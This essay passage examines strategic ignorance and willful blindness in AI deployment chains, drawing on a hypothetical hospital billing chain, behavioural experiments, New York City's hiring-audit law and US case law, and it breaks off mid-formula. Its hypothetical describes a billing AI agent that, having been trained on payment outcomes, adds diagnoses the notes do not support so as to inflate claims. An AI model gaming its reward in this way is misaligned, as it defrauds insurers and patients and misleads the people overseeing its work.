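# Strategic ignorance and willful blindness as obstacles to detecting AI failures in deployment chains

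## What is deliberate ignorance, and who could notice a failure in an AI deployment chain?

Deliberate ignorance is the choice not to find out something that one could. People avoid medical tests and bank statements, and organizations avoid learning about their suppliers. Psychologists and economists study why anyone would choose ignorance, sociologists study how institutions use it, and courts decide when to hold a person who avoided a fact responsible as if they had known it. The subject now bears on artificial intelligence because a company that hires a contractor may also be hiring, without knowing it, an AI system two or three contracts away. If that system goes wrong, nobody will notice unless someone makes the effort to look.

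A *deployment chain* runs from the developer of an AI model, through vendors and contractors, to the buyer and the people the model affects. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip manufacturers to end users. They argue that policy works better the more precisely lawmakers can identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Identifying them is difficult when several firms stand between a model and the person it affects.

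### A hospital group and its bills

Suppose a hospital group hires a contractor to prepare its bills. The contractor buys an AI agent from a software vendor, meaning software that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The vendor pays a developer for access to the language model inside the agent. The agent reads the doctor's notes, picks the billing codes for the visit and drafts a claim. Many of the claims go to Medicare, the US federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The terms below are invented for illustration.

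| Organization | Its part | What it has promised the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and runs it | To the vendor: access on standard terms, with no promise that the output is correct for billing |
| Software vendor | Builds the agent on the model | To the contractor: an agent that works as the manual describes, and a signed statement that the vendor has tested it |
| Billing contractor | Prepares claims with the agent | To the hospital group: accurate, lawful claims and care with patient records |
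| Hospital group | Treats patients and claims payment | To Medicare and other insurers: that each claim is true |

The vendor's signed statement is an *attestation*, a supplier's declaration that it meets a requirement. Buyers often accept one instead of checking. The hospital group could also have bound the vendor to the same standard of accuracy by putting a *flow-down clause* in its contract, a term that a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. A *developer* is an organization that builds an AI model, and a *deployer*, here the billing contractor, is one that uses an AI system in its own work. The hospital group only buys billing, so its managers could sincerely tell a regulator that they use no AI for it.

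Hospitals do use AI for this kind of work. The trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) reported a survey in which 37% of health systems, and 48% of large ones, used generative AI in their billing and payment operations. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) looked at an older technology, statistical models that classify or score. Among hospitals with any such model, the share using one to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. Such surveys probably miss some of the use that matters most here, since a hospital cannot report a system that its contractor never mentioned.

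*Misaligned behavior* is conduct by an AI system in pursuit of something other than what its developer, deployer or user intended. In the hospital chain, everyone wants codes that match the doctor's notes. Suppose the vendor trained the agent partly on how much insurers paid for the claims it drafted, and the agent now adds diagnoses that raise the payment but that the notes do not support. Random coding errors would raise some bills and lower others, but these additions raise bills because inflated claims scored better in training. If the contractor had told the agent to inflate the bills, that would be ordinary fraud with a new tool, since a person would have chosen the result.

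### Four ways of not knowing

The hospital group's billing director does not know about the added diagnoses. That ignorance could have any of four histories.

The director's ignorance could be innocent. Perhaps the director reviews a sample of claims every quarter, the samples happen to be clean, nobody complains, and reasonable care would not have uncovered the problem.

The director's ignorance could be the result of carelessness. The director meant to review a sample but was short of staff and never did, with no thought of what the review might show. A reasonably careful hospital would have done the review and seen the pattern.

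*Strategic ignorance* means choosing not to acquire information because having it would bring blame, cost or a duty to act. This time the director cancels the review after realizing that a bad result would oblige the hospital to repay Medicare. The director need not suspect a problem with the claims, and may even think they are probably fine.

Under the legal doctrine of *willful blindness*, courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Two of the hospital's clerks have brought the director examples of diagnoses that appear nowhere in the notes. The director tells them to put nothing more in writing and never opens the file.

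These histories can overlap. A cancelled review can be both strategic and curable ignorance, because the first depends on motive and the second on what a careful person would have done. It can also be only strategic. If ordinary practice did not call for the review, a director who cancelled it for fear of the result was not careless, and was not willfully blind unless they already suspected a problem. A standing policy of asking suppliers nothing also protects the director from a finding of willful blindness, because the director never forms the belief it requires. People who avoid knowledge early and thoroughly may therefore be at less risk of such a finding than people who avoid it late.

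Some scholars use "strategic ignorance" more broadly. The sociologist Linsey McGoey told New Humanist that it is the ability to "exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. She contrasted this with how psychologists and behavioral economists use the term, which is to describe a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), McGoey studied how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic with links to liver failure, and argued that ignorance can help institutions deny liability after a crisis. The narrower definition keeps the psychologists' emphasis on avoidance and McGoey's point that organizations do it too. It leaves out cases where a firm knows a fact and hides it from others.

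### What counts as knowing

*Actual knowledge* of a fact means being aware of it, not just having had the chance to learn it. This difference decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the administrators of his retirement plans for investing too much in hedge funds and similar assets. They argued that he sued too late, because the law gave him three years from the day he had "actual knowledge" of their choices. They had sent him disclosures, and their records showed that he had repeatedly visited the website that held many of them, but he testified that he did not remember reviewing the relevant ones. The Court unanimously held that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of what is in a disclosure he received but did not read. It left room to argue that willful blindness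 can support a finding of actual knowledge. The case concerned one pension statute, but if a court read a contract the same way, a billing contractor that mentioned its AI agent on page 60 of an unread annex would not necessarily have given the hospital actual knowledge of it.

*Constructive knowledge* is knowledge that the law attributes to someone because reasonable care would have revealed the fact. A single word can determine whether a rule requires actual or constructive knowledge. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on commercial dealings that US states enact. The Maine Legislature's *Notice; knowledge*, part of Maine's version, uses "knowledge," "discover" and "learn" to mean actual knowledge. But a person has "notice" of a fact if the circumstances they know of give them reason to know it.

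The same section also covers organizations, where one employee may know what another does not. Information that an organization receives takes effect for a transaction when it reaches the person handling that transaction, or when it would have reached them if the organization had kept reasonable routines for passing on significant information. In a dispute under the code, then, a hospital group could not count on protecting itself by keeping the clerks' reports from the director.

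A *knowledge trigger* is a rule under which a duty or liability begins only once a party knows, discovers or becomes aware of something. Medicare has one for money paid in error. Under the current federal regulation, the eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, a hospital must report and return an overpayment, generally within 60 days of identifying it. It has identified an overpayment when it "knowingly receives or retains" the money. "Knowingly" is defined as in the False Claims Act, the federal statute against false claims for government money. The Eleventh Circuit's model jury instruction, *False Claims Act*, lists what the word covers: actual knowledge, and deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether the information is true. In a 1999 decision reproduced on the legal research site Alexi, another federal appeals court put mere negligence and innocent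 mistakes outside the Act.

Until the end of 2024, the rule was broader. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a hospital also counted as having identified an overpayment if it *should have* done so "through the exercise of reasonable diligence," a standard known as constructive knowledge. In *A New Year, a New Overpayment Rule*, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims said the change removed liability for mere negligence and expected it to make no difference in most cases. That seems right for the director with the clerks' examples, who is at risk under either wording, but the director who was merely short of staff looks better off under the new one.

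A *duty to inquire* is a legal obligation to look for a fact, even if nothing has yet suggested it. Knowledge triggers often don't include this duty. Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Overpayments*, another law firm's note on the change, reports the Medicare agency's position that the revised rule does not itself require a hospital that knows of one overpayment to investigate related ones, although other laws may. If a hospital does investigate in good faith, the deadline is suspended for up to 180 days.

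Federal privacy rules separate the two even more plainly. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains in *Is a covered entity liable for, or required to monitor, the actions* that a hospital must have a written contract with any contractor that handles patient records but need not monitor whether the contractor keeps to it. If the hospital "finds out" about a material breach, it must get the breach fixed or, where feasible, end the contract. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, a contractor stands in the same position toward its own subcontractors, and the department treats "substantial and credible evidence" of a violation as knowledge. However, a hospital that controls how its contractor does the work can be liable for the contractor's violations, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. These rules don't govern the accuracy of bills, but they are a working example, from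 the same industry, of a chain in which each party must obtain a promise, need not check it, and acquires duties when it learns that someone has broken it.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A patient who paid part of an inflated bill would have to show that a careful hospital would have checked its claims. *Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The patient would then have to show only that the bill caused the loss, and the director's ignorance would be no defense, however it arose. A *safe harbor* protects a party from some liability or penalty under either rule if it meets stated conditions, such as auditing its claims and disclosing what it found.

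### Why nobody asks

The central problem is that each organization in the chain may gain by not asking the next one down. If the hospital group asks how its contractor picks codes, the answer may start the 60-day period. If the contractor asks the vendor the same question, it may have to pass the answer on to the hospital group and risk losing the client. A vendor that tests its agent for inflated codes may find that its attestation was wrong. Asking the developer how the model behaves when payment depends on the output might force the vendor to rebuild its product. As long as nobody asks, each buyer can still point to a supplier's assurance if a problem is discovered.

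The patients cannot ask, because they have no contract with the developer, the vendor or the contractor, and most will never have heard of them. An invented diagnosis may appear in a claim that only the insurer reads.

Silence alone doesn't show that ignorance is strategic, though. Checking an AI system costs money, suppliers keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, and a billing department may employ nobody who could judge the answer to a technical question. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reported a survey in which more than a third of the health systems investing in AI had no formal data policy for it. When Chang and colleagues asked hospitals whether anyone had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy, 15% answered "don't know," and 21% gave that answer about bias. The person answering was typically the chief information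 officer. Larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to have done local evaluations, which suggests that resources explain a good part of the difference. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them locally, but the reason is less clear. They may have had better access to the model, more skill, or less reason to rely on someone else's assurance.

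Research on organizations supports similar caution. Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, examined ignorance at work without treating an organization as a single actor whose strategic intent comes from the top. McGoey, who thinks strategic ignorance is common and effective, concedes that it is hard to point out without seeming conspiratorial and that its most successful cases never come to light. This is a problem for anyone making the accusation, because a theory that predicts evidence will be missing can fit any hospital that failed to ask a question.

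So motive has to be shown. An email from the director giving the repayment rule as the reason for cancelling the review would show it. Refusing to look at test results that the vendor offers for free would suggest it, since neither cost nor secrecy could explain the refusal. If people look less when knowing has worse consequences, while the price and difficulty of looking stay the same, they are probably avoiding those consequences.

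## Do people and organizations really avoid knowledge that would oblige them to act?

In a laboratory, researchers can hold constant what it takes to learn a fact and see whether people still avoid it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. One participant, the chooser, picks option A or B, which sets the pay of both the chooser and a second participant, who has no say. The chooser always gets $6 for A and $5 for B. The other person's pay depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing.

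| Option | Conflicting version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chooser $6, other person $1 | Chooser $6, other person $5 |
| B | Chooser $5, other person $5 | Chooser $5, other person $1 |

In the conflicting version, the chooser could give up one dollar so that the other person got four more. In the aligned version, the option that paid the chooser more also paid the other person more. Choosers did not know which version they were in but could find out for free by clicking a button. A control group saw the conflicting payoffs from the start.

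About three-quarters of the control group gave up the dollar, compared with fewer than four in ten of the choosers who faced the same payoffs but had to click to see them. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the research that followed, reports the share who chose without clicking as 44%.

Not clicking doesn't prove that someone wanted an excuse, because a person who cares only about money would take the $6 in either version and have no use for the button. But only about a quarter of the control group took the $6 when they could see what it cost the other person, while 44% of the people given the button didn't click it. This suggests that some of those who didn't click would have been fair if someone had told them the payoffs.

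The groups were small, but other researchers have repeated the result many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind design, which makes it hard to argue that choosers only wanted to look good to the experimenters. Grossman and Hua compiled ignorance rates from 14 published studies that used the game. The rates ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, and 1,492 of the 3,332 participants stayed ignorant. In some studies, people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money.

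The largest synthesis is the meta-analysis *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023). It pooled 56 treatment effects from variations of the experiment, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic behavior fell by 15.6 percentage points.

### Excuses and inattention

It is hard to tell how many of those 40% wanted an excuse and how many just weren't paying attention, because both groups do nothing. Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. The screen layout matters a lot, as one would expect if many people weren't paying attention. In an earlier experiment of Grossman's, ignorance was most common when participants had to act to see the payoffs, less common when they had to choose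 actively between looking and not looking, and rarest when they had to act to avoid seeing them. Another experiment cut ignorance substantially by moving the decision to look onto a separate screen, although an earlier, similar change had made almost no difference.

Inattention can't explain all of the avoidance, though. Participants who start out ignorant readily click the button when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. If they had simply failed to notice the button, they would miss it in that case too. Grossman and Hua also report that people avoid information less when being fair costs them less, which makes sense if they are avoiding the obligation that comes with knowing.

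The effect also depends on the setting, for reasons nobody fully understands. Experiments have found no effect among Norwegian participants, for some kinds of donation, or in relationships of trust, and small changes in wording can shift how many people look at the information. The 40% is therefore an average over quite different situations, and I would be wary of applying it to hospital billing directors.

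### Ignorance inside organizations

A manager rarely decides alone whether to look for problems. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people can keep a biased belief much more easily when their peers share it, so a manager may find it easier not to ask about the software in a department where nobody else does. Sociologists have two main accounts of how ignorance works on this larger scale, which differ on whether anyone has to want it.

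McGoey argues that ignorance can be as productive for an institution as knowledge, rather than just a gap it would like to fill. Ignorance helps an institution deny liability after a crisis, but it also has uses before one, because an institution that does not know about a danger can keep selling and keep its authority. Experts' ignorance is especially useful, because if the people best placed to know about a problem did not know, everyone else can say that nobody could have. In the hospital chain, the software vendor could be the expert, since the contractor can ask how a billing firm could have spotted what the engineers missed.

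Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how an organization can keep its members uninformed without anyone planning it. Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. She described *structural secrecy*, in which an organization's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing what others in it know. Specialists divide the work, and each sees a part. Reports get shorter and lose doubts as they move up the hierarchy. Outside overseers depend on the organization for their information. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

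The two accounts predict different things. If structure alone keeps the billing director from hearing about the invented diagnoses, an easy way to pass on information should help, and the director should welcome it. If ignorance is useful to the hospital, the director will find reasons to turn it down. The two causes can also combine, since a manager may inherit a structure that hides bad news and then see no reason to change it.

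### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The closest field evidence on AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

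For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents in the autumn of 2023, acting as job seekers and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers could confirm 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

The researchers explain why nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the researchers,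 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, has never heard of the law, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is still looking for an auditor. The employer might also have posted the report where the students couldn't find it, emailed its notices to applicants, or finished an audit and withheld the result. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it didn't.

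Employers have a reason to avoid the audit required by Local Law 144. The law sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, but other laws forbid discrimination, and a published audit could help someone sue. No federal safe harbor protected employers that published their audits. As a rule of thumb, enforcers often expect each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The researchers calculated that ignoring Local Law 144 for a year would cost at most $547,500 in fines, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

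The published results are what one would expect if employers were acting on that reason. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports fell below 80%, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 80% before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

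Shelving a finished audit is better evidence of concealment than of strategic ignorance, because the employer knows what the audit found. Employers that never commissioned an audit matter more here. Some may have feared the result, and others may have read the rules correctly and concluded that they had nothing to audit. The study cannot distinguish between these groups, but it does show that a law can give employers a reason not to commission an audit and leave outsiders unable to tell who acted on that reason.

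This is made worse because the law binds employers, most of whom lease their tools from vendors. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the training data and inner workings needed for a proper audit.

### What the city's enforcers found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department received two. The low number is unsurprising, since applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. Those who did suspect something had trouble reaching the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that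 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had published audits. Even a perfect review of them would therefore have missed every employer that published nothing.

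The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells AI audits, report that the department cited limited resources. That may well be true, and a city agency has less to fear from a bad result than an employer does. Still, it is hard to tell from outside whether an agency lacks the resources to look or would rather not.

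Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If employers publish many more audits once they expect someone to check, that would suggest that at least some employers had previously chosen not to publish.

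Governments have similar gaps in what they know about their own AI. A state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). In an earlier audit of state agencies, the Comptroller found that none had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability (BABL AI, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*). Public agencies also have reasons to avoid bad news, but these findings fit Vaughan's account at least as well as McGoey's.

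A more direct measure would be the share of companies that ask their vendors and contractors about AI, and how that share changes when an answer would create a duty to act. Good figures on this are scarce, and the hospital surveys did not cover it. Even such figures would not show how much buyers learn from the answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines that problem for public agencies that vet AI using vendors' own reports.

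### From the laboratory to firms with lawyers

In the experiments, a large minority of people passed up free and useful information when it might oblige them to give something away. The results also suggest that how much people avoid such information depends on their incentives, which matters for anyone designing a rule.

They are much weaker evidence of how often a company would do the same. A participant in the game decides alone, in minutes, about a few dollars, and the excuse mostly protects their self-image, whereas a company's excuse has to persuade a court or a regulator. The nearest laboratory evidence is an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, which Grossman and Hua cite as showing that ignorance can protect people from blame by others, but the people assigning blame in it were not judges with the power to demand emails.

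Legal advice could make a company more or less likely to avoid knowledge. A lawyer can tell the billing director exactly which fact would start the repayment deadline, whereas a participant in an experiment only vaguely senses that the answer might be unwelcome. Such advice should make avoidance more precise and perhaps more common. But a lawyer can also warn about willful blindness, and a large company, unlike the game, has auditors and compliance staff whose job is to find problems.

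Companies can also look and keep the answer private, an option that Dana, Weber and Kuang's choosers didn't have when they decided whether to click the button. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which can keep communications between lawyer and client out of an opponent's hands. Companies already handle many data breaches this way. An employer could then learn more about its hiring software without job applicants learning anything new.

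## When does the law treat someone who avoided knowing as if they knew?

American courts developed their answer largely in drug cases. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the conviction of a man who had driven from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. Some evidence suggested that he was lying, but other evidence suggested that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to guess what was in it, and deliberately avoided finding out.

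The charges required proof that Jewell acted "knowingly." The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he did not know about the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth."

The majority upheld the conviction. It reasoned that a person who deliberately stays ignorant is as much to blame as one who knows, and that people commonly say they "know" things they are not certain of. It also argued that many couriers could truthfully swear they had no positive knowledge of their load, and that drug traffickers would take full advantage of this if it were a defense.

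Four of the thirteen judges dissented. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote for them that the instruction had three defects. First, it did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico who decides to take home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without learning what is inside, and who has done nothing wrong. Second, the instruction did not tell jurors that they must acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs. Third, it let them convict a man they thought was truly ignorant, even though the statute required knowledge.

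The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now includes Kennedy's first two points. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish." Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant's motive was to have a defense later, so a person can be willfully blind without being strategically ignorant.

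### The fryer and the patent lawyer

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil dispute between manufacturers. SEB, a French company, held the US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that wanted to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam that month.

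SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts are infringement. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that standard but upheld the verdict because the evidence met a stricter test. Under that test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The opinion distinguishes this from recklessness and negligence.

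| State of mind | What the person believes | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Does not know of the risk, but should | Goes ahead |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustified risk | Goes ahead |
| Willful blindness | Thinks the fact is highly probable | Goes ahead, and acts to avoid confirming it |

The Court placed willful blindness above recklessness because it was using the doctrine as a substitute for knowledge. It had just ruled that the patent statute requires knowledge, and accepting mere awareness of a risk would have undone that ruling. The lower court's test was too weak on both parts, because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent to a risk without doing anything to avoid learning more.

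Pentalpha's conduct met both requirements. The company had researched the market and thought SEB's fryer worth copying. Its president, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. Most tellingly, Sham did not inform the lawyer of the copying. The justices could think of no reason for this except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability."

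The lawyer's letter was much like an attestation, since Pentalpha could show it to anyone who asked whether the fryer was legal. Suppose the hospital group's director is already fairly sure that the bills are wrong, and hires an auditor without mentioning the AI agent or the clerks' examples. A clean audit obtained that way would probably hurt the group in court.

Kennedy, now on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and a person can think that infringement is highly probable and still conclude that there is none. He doubted that the two states of mind are always equally blameworthy. A lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand may not be as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and the difference may depend on the lawyer's reasons. Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors can infer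 actual knowledge from circumstances like Pentalpha's. That may be right about Pentalpha, but it is less convincing for a courier who never looked in the compartment, the case that worried the majority in *Jewell*.

### Is failing to ask a way of avoiding the truth?

Most buyers in a deployment chain simply don't ask, which is less elaborate than what Sham did. *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), a decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, shows how much not asking can protect them.

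Nicholas Janis, a gambler, partly owned a house and rented it out through a bookmaker he knew. An illegal gambling business used it to take bets by telephone. Prosecutors charged Janis with helping the business, which required proof that he knew how his tenants would use the house. The trial judge gave what lawyers call the *ostrich instruction*, telling jurors they could infer that Janis knew if he had strong suspicions and "shut his eyes for fear that he would learn."

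Prosecutors pointed out that the house was a short way off the road Janis took to work. He could easily have driven past to see what was going on, but he never did. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the court, held that the instruction did not cover this. It would have applied if the house had stood on Janis's usual route and he had changed his route to avoid seeing it. Janis had "failed to display curiosity," but he had done nothing to stop the truth from reaching him. The court ordered a new trial.

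Posner was guarding against the danger that jurors might use the instruction to convict merely negligent people of crimes that require intent. Critics had warned of this, including Robbins (1990) in *Ostrich Instruction*, which the opinion cites. Posner recognized that avoidance can also be purely mental, as when a person cuts off normal curiosity "by an effort of will," but he found no evidence of that either.

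The decision is reassuring for a company that buys services. A hospital group that never asks its contractor about AI is like Janis driving to work by his usual road, because it doesn't have to do anything to avoid finding out. In most deployment chains, the buyer receives information about the model only if it asks.

The same court has since limited how far passivity protects people who have been warned. LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026) reproduces the court's August 2026 decision about a chiropractor who owned a medical practice in Illinois. The practice used a code meant for surgically implanted devices to bill Medicare for a pain-relief device that staff stuck to a patient's ear and that fell off after about a week. Medicare paid an average of $6,500 for each device, which cost the practice $500 or less. Six employees separately questioned the code.

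Musselman wrote to the manufacturer that she was worried about committing fraud, and he sent her to a consultant who worked for his company. The consultant told her the code was correct. But an adviser and an article that an employee had sent her had warned her not to rely on sellers for advice about codes. A jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 20 months in prison.

Musselman argued on appeal that someone who makes inquiries has not buried her head in the sand. The court answered that a person cannot protect herself by asking an obviously unreliable source while leaving better ones untried. Musselman could have called Medicare or hired a coder with no stake in the answer. The court held that even if there was little evidence of outward acts of avoidance, a failure to ask "natural and obvious questions" can support the ostrich instruction, particularly when the defendant has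 heightened duties and has seen many red flags. Musselman owned the business and oversaw its billing.

If a hospital has seen signs of false billing and asks only the vendor whose product produced the bills for an attestation, it may therefore be no better off than if it had asked nobody.

*Musselman* is still a limited precedent. The trial judge had called the instruction a close call, and the appeals court deferred to that judgment. It also said that defendants need not investigate exhaustively. A failure to ask is hard to reconcile with the "deliberate actions" that *Global-Tech* requires, although the Supreme Court's footnotes quote, without criticism, a lower court that counted an intentional failure to investigate. *Musselman* suggests that failing to ask becomes legally risky once there are specific warnings. A buyer who has received none is still in roughly Janis's position.

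### The wider reach of the False Claims Act

Musselman's prosecutors had to prove a crime, but a civil case under the False Claims Act is easier in one important respect. Reckless disregard of the truth is enough, and a hospital can be reckless without taking any step to avoid the facts.

The Supreme Court explained these terms in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. The chains had to report their "usual and customary" prices, and the whistleblowers said the chains reported list prices even though many customers paid a discounted price. The chains replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it the way they claimed to.

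The Court unanimously held that a lawyer's plausible reading, produced afterward, was not enough to defeat the case, because the Act depends on what the defendants believed when they submitted the claims. A defendant is deliberately ignorant under the Act if they are aware of a substantial risk that a claim is false and intentionally avoid checking. They are reckless if they are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false and submit it anyway. A "substantial risk" sounds easier to prove than the "high probability" required in *Global-Tech*.

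Because the Court emphasized actual belief, a hospital director who privately thought the bills looked wrong cannot use an ambiguous billing manual as a defense. The same emphasis helps a director who never thought about the matter, since there is no suspicion to prove. The Court left open whether a defendant could also be reckless for missing a risk so obvious that they should have seen it. For AI in billing, this could be the most important question about the Act, because a hospital that never asks its contractor anything may have no beliefs about the contractor's software.

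### Whose knowledge counts?

Most of these cases concern one person's state of mind, or a company whose president made the decisions. In a hospital group, a clerk may know that some diagnoses are missing from the notes, a technician that the contractor uses an AI agent, and an accountant that the average bill has risen. None of them suspects the agent, though together they know enough to suspect it.

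*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) explains two main ways that legal systems decide what a company knows. Under the *identification doctrine*, a company is treated as knowing what the people who direct it know. This gives senior managers a reason to keep bad news from reaching them. Doing so is less useful under a theory of *collective knowledge*, which lets a court add together what different employees know.

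The leading American case for adding together what different employees know is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, the customer James McDonough handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount but did not. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule.

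The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that large companies divide information among their staff and should not escape responsibility just because no single employee knew all of it. But collective knowledge alone was not enough to convict, because the jury also had to find that the bank acted willfully. The jury could find this if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

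The main criticism of the theory is still the bank's objection that adding up innocent fragments can make a company guilty of knowing something that nobody in it knew. In 2010 another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected collective knowledge as a way of proving a False Claims Act case. It held in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* that the theory would create liability for a loose kind of constructive knowledge that the Act does not cover. A critic can also argue that prosecutors hardly needed the theory to convict the Bank of New England, since a former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because he was "a good customer." But McDonough and both head tellers were acquitted at the same trial, and only the bank was convicted.

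Even the broad version adds together only what a company's own employees know, which limits its reach in deployment chains. If the clerk, the technician and the accountant all work for the billing contractor, their knowledge belongs to the contractor. A court might still attribute it to the hospital if the contractor legally acts as the hospital's agent, but contracts often describe suppliers as independent. So if a hospital contracts out the work, a court may not include the relevant knowledge when it adds up what the hospital knew.

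### Measuring what a company could have found out

A company's records may contain a fact that no employee has read, but an AI system can search millions of emails and bills in seconds. Perrier, a researcher in Sydney, proposes measuring a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably the company could establish a fact.

The proposal gives a score to each procedure the company could use to check a given fact:

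score = (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 + *T*/*τ*)

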